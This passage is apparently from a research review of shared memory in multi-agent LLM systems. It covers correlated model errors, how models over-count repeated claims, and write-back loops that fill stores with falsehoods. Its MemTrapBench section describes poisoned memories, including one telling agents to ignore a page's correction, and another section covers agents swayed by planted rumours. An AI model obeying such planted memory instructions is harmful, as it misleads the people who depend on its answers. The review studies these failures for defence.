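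A system that always sided with the minority would do well in the first column, so a good result there means little by itself. The other columns make it less likely that CAMA is simply siding with the minority, as does its score of 67.3 on the benchmark's fact-consolidation tasks, compared with 51.3 for plain RAG.

The grouping made the largest difference. Without it, CAMA recovered 48.2% of correct minorities, compared with 63.4% when it kept the grouping but ignored recorded links. The reworded searches mattered most when the initial evidence was insufficient. Without them, the share of such cases that CAMA resolved fell from 36.2% to 15.3%. CAMA averaged 14,600 tokens per question, over four times as many as plain RAG but about half as many as MADAM-RAG.

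The test conditions favored CAMA because Lin and colleagues made the copies themselves, recorded where each one came from, and used such records to train the network. Agents using a real store may restate a claim less predictably and leave no link to its source. The results show that discounting copies can work when their origins are mostly known, but they do not show how well CAMA would identify those origins in a store with poor records.

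### Agents that make the same mistake separately

Two agents can also make the same error without reading each other's work. If both run on similar models, they may misread a datasheet in the same way, for example by mistaking the storage temperature for the operating temperature. Even a complete record of what the agents copied from each other would show no link between their notes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They compared 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for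 random picks.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably share mistakes too. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Copy detection based on shared mistakes is less reliable for LLM agents. Dong and colleagues' basic method treats a shared false value as strong evidence of copying because independent sources should rarely produce the same one. Two LLM agents could do so without any contact. The method might then correctly discount their agreement but wrongly infer that one agent copied the other.

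Kohli measured how much evidence such agreement provides when models vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by Kish's formula the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

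The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little.

Using models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94. A team may therefore gain less from asking several models to confirm "90 °C" than from asking one model to check a second, independent document.

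Kohli's figures come from classification tasks and one set of models, so they may not hold for agents that research facts with tools. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most annotators wasn't always clearly wrong. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models still provided only as much evidence as 2.67 independent votes.

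## How do models answer when retrieved claims repeat, conflict or fall short?

Under Bayes' rule, five copies of a note should count for about as much as one, but language models don't reliably weigh them that way. In controlled tests, some models accepted a false claim far more often after reading it three times than after reading it once. Others responded more to differences in wording. Two of the newest models weighed related reports almost perfectly when the prompt explained how the reports were related. Models can also overlook the right entry when they have it, or answer when no entry settles the question.

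### Six ways to get a wrong answer from a store

In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) compiled an early list of failures from three systems they had built to review research papers, tutor students and answer biomedical questions. An answer may be missing from the documents, rank too low for the retriever to return it, or drop out before the model reads it. The model may also miss it among irrelevant or contradictory text. The last three failures are answers with the wrong format, the wrong level of detail or missing parts.

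The list gives no failure rates. It also has no separate entries for outdated documents or for citations that don't support the answer, and both problems matter more when agents can write to the store.

| Failure | Machine part example | What a shared, writable store changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evidence is absent | No entry gives the temperature limit | An agent can store a guess, which the next agent retrieves as an answer |
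| The evidence is not retrieved | The datasheet note ranks sixth in a top-five search | Each new restatement of "90 °C" competes for the five places |
| The evidence is retrieved but unused | An agent reads the datasheet note and still answers 90 °C | The agent can store its wrong answer as a new entry |
| Distractors outweigh the evidence | Notes on similar parts surround the datasheet note | Every task can add notes, so clutter grows unless something removes it |
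| The evidence is outdated | The manufacturer has since changed the rating | Restating an old figure gives it a new date |
| The cited entry doesn't support the answer | The answer cites a note about storage temperature | The citation may lead to another agent's note instead of a document |

Models can fail to use evidence even when retrieval works perfectly. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models endorse drugs that a patient's genetic mutation makes ineffective. GPT-5 endorsed such a drug in 15.1% of cases even with the contradicting database entry in its prompt. The rates for seven other models ranged from 6.1% to 23.1%.

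Liu and Zhao's audit of stored memories showed that unsupported citations can arise before any agent asks a question. Software can easily check that a citation leads to a source, but the cited text must also be compared with the claim.

### Reading one claim several times

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested repetition with 80 false claims about invented people. The models couldn't have learned anything about these people in training, and the prompts contained no opposing reports. Each model read one or more news reports from invented outlets and judged whether the claim was true. These are the shares of false claims that the models accepted:

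| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
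| Three identical reports and seven about other claims | 40% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they were relying on the reports, not on any sign of whether a claim was true.

Seeing three copies of a claim instead of one made the two small models, Llama and phi4, much more likely to accept it. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash already accepted almost every claim after a single report. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Some of phi4's answers to longer prompts ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, which may explain part of its drop.

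Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted differently worded reports more often than identical ones, while Llama showed the opposite pattern. Agents sharing a memory usually restate a claim in their own words, so the five 90 °C notes in the machine part example could persuade a model like Gemini more than five exact copies would.

The number of outlets mattered too. Llama rejected every claim when all three copies came from one outlet. In a shared store, restatements usually carry the names of different agents, which could have the same effect as different outlets.

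### Irrelevant text in the prompt

Adding seven unrelated reports reduced Llama's acceptance from 71% to 40%. Its rate was similar with ten copies, which made the prompt about the same length, so Llama may have been reacting to length. The unrelated reports did not make phi4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro more cautious.

Much longer prompts can cause a different problem. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tested a model that had to find the right document among a growing number in its prompt, up to about a million tokens. As the number of documents grew, the model picked wrong documents instead of falling back on a default answer. In one of the model's layers, the contribution of the wrong documents' text rose from 0.28 to 0.87 of the length of that layer's output vector. (Contributions can partly cancel out, so these shares need not add up to 1.)

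Barnett and colleagues had found that their tutoring system answered more accurately with a context of 8,000 tokens than with 4,000. The two results are compatible, because a longer context helps when it adds the right passage and can hurt when it mostly adds others. With a shared store, raising k from 5 to 6 adds only the datasheet note, whereas putting the whole store in the prompt adds everything else too.

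### When a repeated claim contradicts a better source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, set claims against each other. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and other things, with one conflicting value in each pair. There were 7,440 such conflicts. The models chose between the two values, first without named sources and then with them. The measure of interest was

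source preference = P(answer with sources named) − P(answer without sources)

where P is the probability that the model gives to one of the two values. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position alone.

When each side had one table, the models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media support in three forms:

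| Social media support for the conflicting value | Average change in preference | Which side the models preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user's table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating the text had far more influence than increasing the number of users behind it. One user's table shown twice was almost as persuasive as tables from two users, while naming two users above a single table had little effect. If the same holds for shared memory, one merged entry that lists five agents would influence a reader less than five separate entries.

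Schuster and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B favoured a table that one user had posted twice, but Metales and colleagues found that the same model rejected every claim when three copies came from one outlet. The tasks may explain this conflict. Metales and colleagues let the model reject a claim, while Schuster and colleagues made it choose between two values, so even a weak preference for repeated text could decide its answer.

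Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition made repetition matter less, but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues got a better result by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combining this with an instruction about credibility. Repetition then changed the model's preference between government and social media by 7.2 points instead of 33.2. The tests used short tables, invented facts and no step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings.

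### When a question has several right answers

Two entries can also conflict because each is right about a different thing. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the professor of the same name in 1956. A system that picks the answer supported by the most documents would probably leave out the professor.

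The RAMDocs dataset has 500 questions with one to three correct answers each. One to three documents support each correct answer, and its creators added up to two documents with false answers and up to two irrelevant ones per question. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false one.

They also built MADAM-RAG, which assigns each document to a separate agent. Each agent first answers from its own document alone. Another model call, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary, and the agents can then revise their answers. This continues for up to three rounds, or until no agent changes its answer. These are the scores on RAMDocs:

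| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 5.8% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| All documents in one prompt | 32.6% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Astute RAG, which groups documents by agreement | 31.8% | 20.8% | 13.0% |
| MADAM-RAG | 34.4% | 26.4% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG scored highest with every model but still got about two thirds or more of the questions wrong. It did better on FaithEval, a set of questions with conflicting documents and one right answer, where it raised Llama's accuracy from 27.3% with a single prompt to 43.1%.

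Wang, Prasad and colleagues varied the number of documents supporting each answer in two further tests with Llama. The first used 200 questions, each with two correct answers and no false documents. One answer had one supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, the single-prompt method left out the answer with less support more often, so its score fell by up to 8%, while MADAM-RAG's score was steadier.

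The second test also used 200 questions, each with two correct answers and one document supporting each answer. Adding one to three documents with the same false answer reduced the scores of both the single-prompt method and Astute RAG by 46%. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy but still scored higher than the other two. False documents therefore lowered scores much more than an imbalance between correct answers did.

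MADAM-RAG gives each document its own agent, so one agent would argue for the datasheet note, but five would argue for the 90 °C notes. This may be one reason why MADAM-RAG recovered fewer outnumbered correct answers in tests by Lin and colleagues than CAMA, which groups entries by source.

A final judge doesn't necessarily stop a group of agents from accepting rumours. In one test in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, agents that read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time when they decided by majority vote. The rate stayed above half when a judge with access to the original material made the decision instead.

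### Telling a model which reports share a source

Metales and colleagues also added a note to the three identical reports saying that all three reprinted one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims without the note and none with it. Flash's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 79%, while the rates for Llama and phi4 barely changed. A plain table listing each report's original source worked about as well as the note on Pro, reducing acceptance to 1%, and better on Flash, reducing it to 49%.

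The notes worked less well when the reports were worded differently. Pro still accepted 36% of the claims after reading that the reports were rewrites of one story, and Flash accepted 97%. This result is more relevant to shared memory than the result for reprints, because an agent's restatement is closer to a rewrite.

Newer models can do considerably better when the prompt describes exactly how reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models 2,976 small true-or-false puzzles. In each puzzle, two sources give three reports each, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly errors from the same source were correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all three reports are always the same). They told the models the correlation, so each answer could be compared with the exact one given by Bayes' rule.

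The exact answer gives three matching reports from one source the following weights, measured in independent reports:

| Link between reports from one source | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku counted three copies as almost three separate reports, even though the prompt identified them as copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost exactly at the two middle levels. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake to Haiku and stayed too close to the prompt's initial probability.

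Opus and Sol had reasoning switched on, while Haiku and Luna had it switched off, so reasoning may explain part of the difference. Shao and colleagues also gave the models complete statistics about the sources, which a shared store almost never has. The result therefore shows that some models can do the calculation, but not that they could identify copies among ordinary notes.

The researchers then told the models to use only the first report from each source. This is correct for exact copies, but it discards evidence when the reports are partly or fully independent. When the reports' errors were unrelated, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their average squared error in probability rose by 0.044. Haiku's error rose by 0.030 in that case and fell by 0.030 with exact copies.

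For example, three measurements of the machine part by one laboratory share a source but can provide more evidence than one. The rule "count each source once" would treat them like three copies of a web page. A store that records only the source's name can't distinguish the two cases.

According to Shao and colleagues, *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that a model that could identify which reports shared an origin or which sources were reliable did not necessarily use that information in its answers.

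### When the model already has an answer

Metales and colleagues' test used invented people, so the models had only the reports to rely on. The models resisted false claims much more when the claims contradicted well-known facts. Without a report, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted 6% to 7% of such claims. They accepted 16% to 31% after three identical reports and 25% to 51% after three differently worded ones.

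This resistance also led models to reject correct information. Three identical reports raised acceptance of genuine changes to known facts from 5% or 6% to between 11% and 39%. If a manufacturer changed a rating that a model had learned in training, the model might reject the new datasheet for the same reason it rejects a false claim.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models often give up their own answers too easily. They first measured how likely a model was to give each answer by itself, then showed it an answer from a tool or another source. Across more than ten million trials with twelve models, the results fitted a rule that for two competing answers can be written as

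new odds = (old odds)^w × strength of the evidence

In arithmetic problems, the models gave their original answers too little weight. This weight, w, was between 0.20 and 0.65, while a model that followed Bayes' rule would have a w of 1. The models gave their original answers less weight when a tool supplied a number than when a user did.

Suppose a model's training makes 70 °C nine times as likely as 90 °C, and a retrieved note favours 90 °C by a factor of 5. By Bayes' rule, 70 °C is still more likely, at odds of 9 to 5. With a w of 0.4, the original odds shrink to about 2.4 to 1 (9^0.4), and the note then makes 90 °C about twice as likely as 70 °C.

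The same rule may explain why models resist false claims about well-known facts. If the original odds are 10,000 to 1, a w of 0.4 reduces them to about 40 to 1. A note with a strength of 5 would still leave the original answer eight times as likely as the new one. Models might therefore keep their original answers about well-known facts but change them about obscure ones, and many of the facts in a working team's store are obscure.

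Kawada and Kellis also found that models were more easily persuaded of mistakes they tended to make themselves. In a team whose agents all run on the same model, one agent's characteristic error could therefore be especially convincing to the others. Checking didn't reliably prevent models from accepting errors. In one set of logic problems, models that had correctly judged an answer invalid still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when it came from outside.

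Studies have disagreed for years about which evidence models follow. According to Schuster and colleagues, a 2022 study by Chen, Zhang and Choi found that models preferred more relevant passages. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models preferred text that agreed with what they had learned in training, and that they also tended to follow the majority. Wan and colleagues (2024) studied how relevance and style make evidence convincing to a model, but did not study the effect of who provided it.

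The newer experiments suggest that these findings apply under different conditions. Repetition has the clearest effect when a model has no prior knowledge of the subject or must choose between equally plausible claims, while prior knowledge matters more for familiar facts. The disagreement over wording is harder to resolve because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 responded in opposite ways to the same prompts.

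### When the evidence is insufficient

A model given only two conflicting tables about an invented person has no basis for choosing between them. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models assigned it less than 3% probability. Only Qwen2.5 32B assigned it more than 50%, at 59%, and naming the two sources reduced this to 46%.

Metales and colleagues found that models abstained more often, but repeated reports largely removed this tendency. When given an "Unsure" option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the false claims after one report, 41% after three identical reports, and none after three differently worded ones. phi4 chose it for 68% after one report and 4% after three identical ones. When told in a note that the reports were copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "Unsure" for every claim.

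An agent that abstains after reading A's note about the machine part might therefore answer confidently once B and C have restated it, even though the store holds no new evidence. Abstention tests that show each claim only once could miss this problem.

### Acting on a memory that is wrong for the task

In most of these experiments, models had to give a single answer. An agent that acts over many steps has more chances to notice that a memory is wrong, because it can compare the memory with what happens. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested whether agents use those chances.

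The MemTrapBench benchmark has 231 browser tasks that typically take about 15 steps. Each task has a correct path and a plausible wrong one. Agents did the tasks without a memory, with a helpful memory, or with a conflicting memory that recommended the wrong path. The software put the memory text directly into the prompt at every step, so agents did not have to retrieve it.

| Model | Success without memory | Change with helpful memory | Change with conflicting memory |
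| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | +29.9 points | −10.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 points | −21.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 points | −26.0 points |

A memory about a different task changed the success rate by less than 3 points, so the advice in the conflicting memory caused the damage rather than the extra text. In one group of tasks, the web page displayed an explicit correction and the memory contained an instruction to ignore it. The success rate fell to zero for three of the four models and to about 2% for the fourth.

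Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger agents suffer more from conflicting memories, but those agents also started with higher success rates. With a conflicting memory, success fell to about 1% for three of the models and 7% for Gemini 3 Flash, so each model's drop was close to its original success rate.

Chen and colleagues tested how often agents followed the bad advice on 77 tasks from WebArena, a web navigation benchmark. Although the five models differed in ability, their first actions followed the conflicting memory at similar rates, from 63% to 72%. When agents followed it, they succeeded in 17% to 31% of tasks, compared with 23% to 49% on the same tasks without a memory.

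The two Qwen models also rarely recovered after a conflicting memory led them off course. Only 7% to 15% of those runs later returned to the path the agent had taken without the memory. The researchers had chosen these 77 WebArena tasks because memory affected their outcome, so the figures for them probably overstate the effect in ordinary use. Across 684 WebArena tasks, memories that the system had generated itself raised or lowered the two models' success rates by at most 2.3 percentage points.

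Moving the memory text from the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, to the end of each page description changed the damage by at most half a point in the three models tested. Chen and colleagues infer that the damage would also be similar for memories returned by a tool, but they didn't test this.

Chen and colleagues' result is consistent with earlier evidence that position matters. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), which they cite, found that a passage's position in a long context affects whether a model uses it. In MemTrapBench, the agent saw a short memory at every step in one of two prominent places, so it was unlikely to overlook the memory. An agent could still miss an entry in the middle of a hundred others.

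Warning the agent to verify the memory before acting on it reduced the damage to Qwen3.5-27B by 17.2 points, but also reduced the gain from helpful memories by 11.0 points. Kwon's warnings about unverified clearances had a similar drawback. Chen and colleagues got better results by letting the agent try first without a memory and adding a helpful one only if it failed. On the 77 WebArena tasks, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate to 50.6%, from 41.6% when it always had the memory. The method needs a reliable way to recognise failure. A browser task with a clear goal can provide one, but an agent that answers "90 °C" may get no sign of an error until someone heats the part.

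## What happens when agents write back what they have read?

When an agent retrieves a false entry, such as "90 °C", repeats it in its answer and stores that answer, the next agent can retrieve one more false entry. This write-back loop doesn't always fill a store with errors. In one set of experiments, the same model started with equally contaminated stores and left some almost free of errors and others almost entirely false.

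### One turn of the loop

In each turn, the retriever returns k entries, an agent answers a question from them, and the software adds the answer to the store. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop in a store that never deletes or changes an entry. It tracks f, the share of the store's n entries that are false.

The machine part store has six entries, five of them false, so f is 5/6, or 83%. Another "90 °C" entry would raise f to 6/7 (86%), while another "70 °C" entry would lower it to 5/7 (71%). An agent that repeated the false figure half the time would lower f to about 79% on average. For f to grow on average, the agent would have to repeat the false figure more than 83% of the time.

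How often an agent does this depends on what it has just read. Chen and colleagues call this relationship the copy function, γ(φ). It is the probability that the agent states a false value when a fraction φ of the retrieved entries state one. For example, γ(0.6) applies when three of five retrieved entries are false. Averaging over the sets of entries that a search might return gives γ_eff(f), and then

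average change in f per write ≈ (γ_eff(f) − f) / n

Here n is the size of the store. The paper's introduction defines n as the number of entries retrieved, but its formulas and figures only work with the definition used here. Because n is in the denominator, each write matters less as the store grows.

The share of false entries also has an upper limit. For a store of n entries that started with one true entry and never deletes anything, the limit is (n − 1)/n, or 99.4% when n is 160.

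Chen and colleagues ran the loop with five open-weight models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each store began with ten entries about one figure for an invented company. One or nine of these entries gave a false figure that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight entries at random, asked the model for the figure and stored its answer.

### When a single false entry spreads

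A simple case shows where the study's threshold of 1/k comes from. Suppose a store of n entries holds one false entry, and the software picks k entries at random. The false entry is among them with probability k/n. If the agent copies it with probability c, the next write is false with probability ck/n. The share of false entries grows on average if this probability exceeds the current share of 1/n, which happens when c is greater than 1/k.

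With k at 8, the threshold is 12.5%, so an agent that ignores a lone false entry 80% of the time would still spread it, because it copies the entry the other 20%. A larger k lowers the threshold, since the false entry is retrieved more often. But it also puts more true entries next to the false one, which may make the agent less likely to copy it.

The threshold holds only if the agent adds one entry per step, the store never removes any, and the software picks entries at random. The simple case also assumes that the agent makes no errors of its own when all the entries it reads are true.

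Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, using another real capital as the false value. The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs, and in 39 of 40 on invented facts. These figures are less impressive than they look because a two-outcome prediction is easy to get right if most runs go the same way, and because the researchers generally measured the copy function in the same runs it was meant to predict.

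In a separate, harder test, Chen and colleagues measured the copy function on half of the topics and used it to simulate the other half. The simulated share of runs that ended mostly false was off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. An earlier version based on only three topics was off by 28 points.

Models copy falsehoods more readily when the facts are less familiar to them. When all the retrieved entries were false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the least familiar facts and 41% of the time for the most familiar. Invented facts are therefore a harsh test, although many of the facts in a working team's store would be just as unfamiliar to the model.

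The equation is less accurate for stores that are already mostly false. When 90% of entries were false at the start, it predicted that this share would fall for four of the five models. With those four models, the store still ended up mostly false in 68% to 82% of runs.

### Why runs end mostly false or mostly clean

Runs rarely ended in the middle. Of 220 runs that started at 90% false, 39 ended at 31% or lower, 173 ended at 51% or higher, and eight ended in between. The low group averaged 16% and the high group averaged 95%.

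On average, 79% of a store's entries were false at the end of a run, but only 18 of the 220 runs ended within ten points of that. The median, 98%, was a better summary, with 150 runs within ten points of it. Neither figure shows that some stores became almost free of false entries.

Two runs with Gemma 3 27B ended very differently, although the first search in both returned seven false entries and one true one. In one run, the model answered correctly and went on to write 148 true answers out of 150. In the other, it gave the false figure and never wrote a true answer. The final false share was 7% in the first run and 99% in the second.

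The split happens because agents are more likely to copy a false entry when they retrieve more of them, so each write makes similar writes more likely. To check this, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a random process that wrote a false answer 30% of the time regardless of what the store held. With random writes, 113 of 300 runs ended with the store between 35% and 50% false, compared with 7 of the 220 runs with real models.

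In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen by step 2 correctly predicted the final outcome, and waiting until step 30 did not improve the prediction. Chen and colleagues first attributed this early predictability to the small size of the store at the start, but withdrew the explanation when their own calculations contradicted it. They have not confirmed another mechanism.

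How often stores end up mostly false is also uncertain. It happened in seven of the first 15 runs but in 173 of the later 220, largely because the outcome depends on the topic and the first runs covered only three topics. Larger models are not necessarily safer, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the store mostly false in all 20 of its runs. Stores that start mostly true can also end up mostly false. One model's store began with 10% false entries and ended up mostly false in half of its runs.

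### Verified entries work best early

A system can interrupt the loop by checking some answers against a reliable source and storing the verified result. Chen and colleagues compared three schedules for doing this in stores that started at 90% false. Without any verified entries, 47% of runs ended mostly false. These are the shares with them:

| Verified entries in 150 steps | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
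| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

The last row shows that adding 45 verified entries at the end had no effect on the outcome. This is partly because the same number of true entries changes the false share less in a large store than in a small one. Adding 15 true entries to a store of ten, nine of them false, cut the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding 15 to a store of 145 that was also 90% false cut it only to 82%. Early entries also change what the agent reads for the rest of the run.

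Each figure in the table comes from only 15 runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The benefit of early verification with 15 entries was smaller than Chen and colleagues had predicted. The ranking of the three schedules is better supported, because it also held in a larger test with 220 runs per schedule.

Checking new entries for agreement is an alternative that takes less work, but it can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues tested a gate that admits an entry only if it matches the majority. The gate helped or made no difference in stores that started with mostly true entries, but in stores that started with mostly false ones, it rejected corrections and pushed the share of false entries to 99.3% with every model. Labels showing where entries came from didn't help unless they were correlated with the truth.

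### What changes when the retriever ranks entries

In all of these runs, the software picked entries at random, while most real stores rank them by similarity. When Chen and colleagues used an embedding model to pick entries instead, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% among stores that started 10% false. Among stores that started 90% false, it rose to 100%.

Random selection gives the agent a new sample at each step, so it sometimes reads several false entries even when most of the store is true, or the reverse. The ranked search returned the same eight entries on all 59 consecutive steps, so the agent kept reading mostly true or mostly false entries, depending on what those eight contained. Mixing the two methods gave results in between. In stores that started 10% false, 45% of runs ended mostly false when all eight entries were random, 15% when four were, and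 none when the ranking chose all eight.

Chen and colleagues tried ranking entries with an embedding model, a word-matching method and a method that compares short strings of characters. None could separate the true figure from the false one, because the question contained neither.

The researchers therefore limit their thresholds to random retrieval, so the 12.5% figure can't be applied directly to a working store. In the machine part store, a top-five search returns only the 90 °C notes, so ranking would keep returning the false figure. Agents also reword what they store, so a new restatement may outrank an old note. The entries in the experiment were nearly uniform, which probably helped keep the top eight fixed.

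Searching again after a wrong answer can help when the search is random, because the true entry is still in the store and a second search could find it. When 90% of a store's entries were false, Gemma answered correctly after 19% of single random searches, but for 63% of the questions, at least one of eight independent searches led to the right answer. With a fixed ranking, the second search would return the same entries as the first.

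### From one agent to several

Chen and colleagues tested a single agent that read its own notes. Parts of the model should carry over to a team, although nobody has tested this in the same set-up. If several agents take turns, the store still gains one entry at a time and the upper limit of (n − 1)/n still applies. The copy probability becomes the average of the agents' copy probabilities, weighted by how often each agent writes.

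Suppose k is 8, four agents each copy a lone false entry 15% of the time, and a fifth agent never copies it. If all five write equally often, the average copying rate is 12%, just below the 12.5% threshold. If the fifth agent writes half as often as the others, the average rises to about 13.3% and the error spreads. A team's reliability could therefore depend on which agents write most.

An agent that only reads does not change the false share. An agent with its own source, such as agent F with the datasheet, works like a supplier of verified entries, so it helps most if it joins early. If routing limits each team to searching its own part of the store, each part has its own false share and could end up at a different extreme.

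Simultaneous writes are harder to model. In Li and colleagues' test system, a new claim becomes readable only in the next round, so several agents could store the same error before any of them sees a correction. Chen and colleagues state that their threshold changes when more than one write occurs per step, but they did not test this case.

### Stores that replace entries

Many systems overwrite old entries. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, describe a memory with four slots per task. Two hold evidence from successful attempts and two from failed ones, and new experience updates or replaces what is in them. They derive a limit for memories with a fixed number of slots:

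share of wrong slots in the long run ≤ p / (p + q)

Here p is the highest probability that a correct slot becomes wrong at an update, and q is the lowest probability that a wrong slot becomes correct. The limit is the point where slots go wrong as fast as they recover. If p is 2% and q is 8%, at most 20% of the slots are wrong on average.

Such a store can settle at a moderate level of error, whereas the runs in Chen and colleagues' experiments mostly ended near one extreme. But the limit is useful only if p stays low and q stays high. When agents copy what they read, p is likely to rise and q to fall as errors accumulate. If p reached 60% and q dropped to 5%, the limit would be 92%. A store that replaces entries can also overwrite the datasheet note, which a store that only adds entries would keep.

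Yang and colleagues define a wrong slot as one whose memory gets credit for successes without having helped. The 90 °C notes are a similar case, because they look useful as long as every task stays below 70 °C, but a wrong slot isn't the same as a false claim. Their system averaged 0.753 on three benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best competitor tested on all three, and kept 84.4% less in memory. These results show that a small memory can work well, but they don't measure how many of its slots were wrong.

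### Collections that fill with model-written text

The loop can also run through public documents. A model answers a question from a web page, someone publishes the answer, and a search engine later returns it as a source. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have started to study retrieval collections in which models write a growing share of the text. For example, *LLM-generated text may harm your retrieval!* (2026) proposes a method for detecting model-written text.

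The problem is better known in training, where models trained on the output of earlier models tend to get worse, a process called model collapse. Later work found that developers can avoid it by adding new text to the original data instead of replacing it. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this may not protect a store that agents search. Training averages over the whole collection, while an agent reads only a few entries, so chance has a larger effect. Developers can also reuse the original data in every round of training, but a store usually receives only a limited number of verified entries.

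A retriever that favours model-written text could speed up the loop. In some of the tests of source bias described earlier, retrievers ranked LLM-written passages above human-written ones. Suppose that model-written copies of a false claim make up 20% of the documents on a topic. A neutral search for five documents would return one copy on average. If a biased retriever returns two, the agent sees the claim as often as it would with a neutral search if copies made up 40% of the documents.

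This is a calculation, and the experiments with invented stores can't show how often it happens on the web. Chen and colleagues make no claim about how common the loop is in stores people use.

### Errors that agents keep as lessons

Agents also store rules they infer from experience, and an error in a rule can survive after the rule is deleted. Suppose a team's memory contains the incorrect rule "this type of part can run at 85 °C". An agent follows it and stores a record of the job. Someone then deletes the rule, but a later agent reads the job record and infers the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

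Their remedy is to keep the records of past tasks but discard the rules. For each new task, the system retrieves relevant records and either uses them directly or has an LLM write temporary guidance. They compared this with storing the guidance for later tasks, using ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the success rates on new tasks after ten rounds of learning:

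| Model | Tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance was better in all four comparisons. Across a wider set of nine combinations of model and benchmark, the method averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for a memory of raw records and 49.0% for a memory of rules. Combining records and rules gave 49.3%, so adding the records did not make up for the harm done by the rules.

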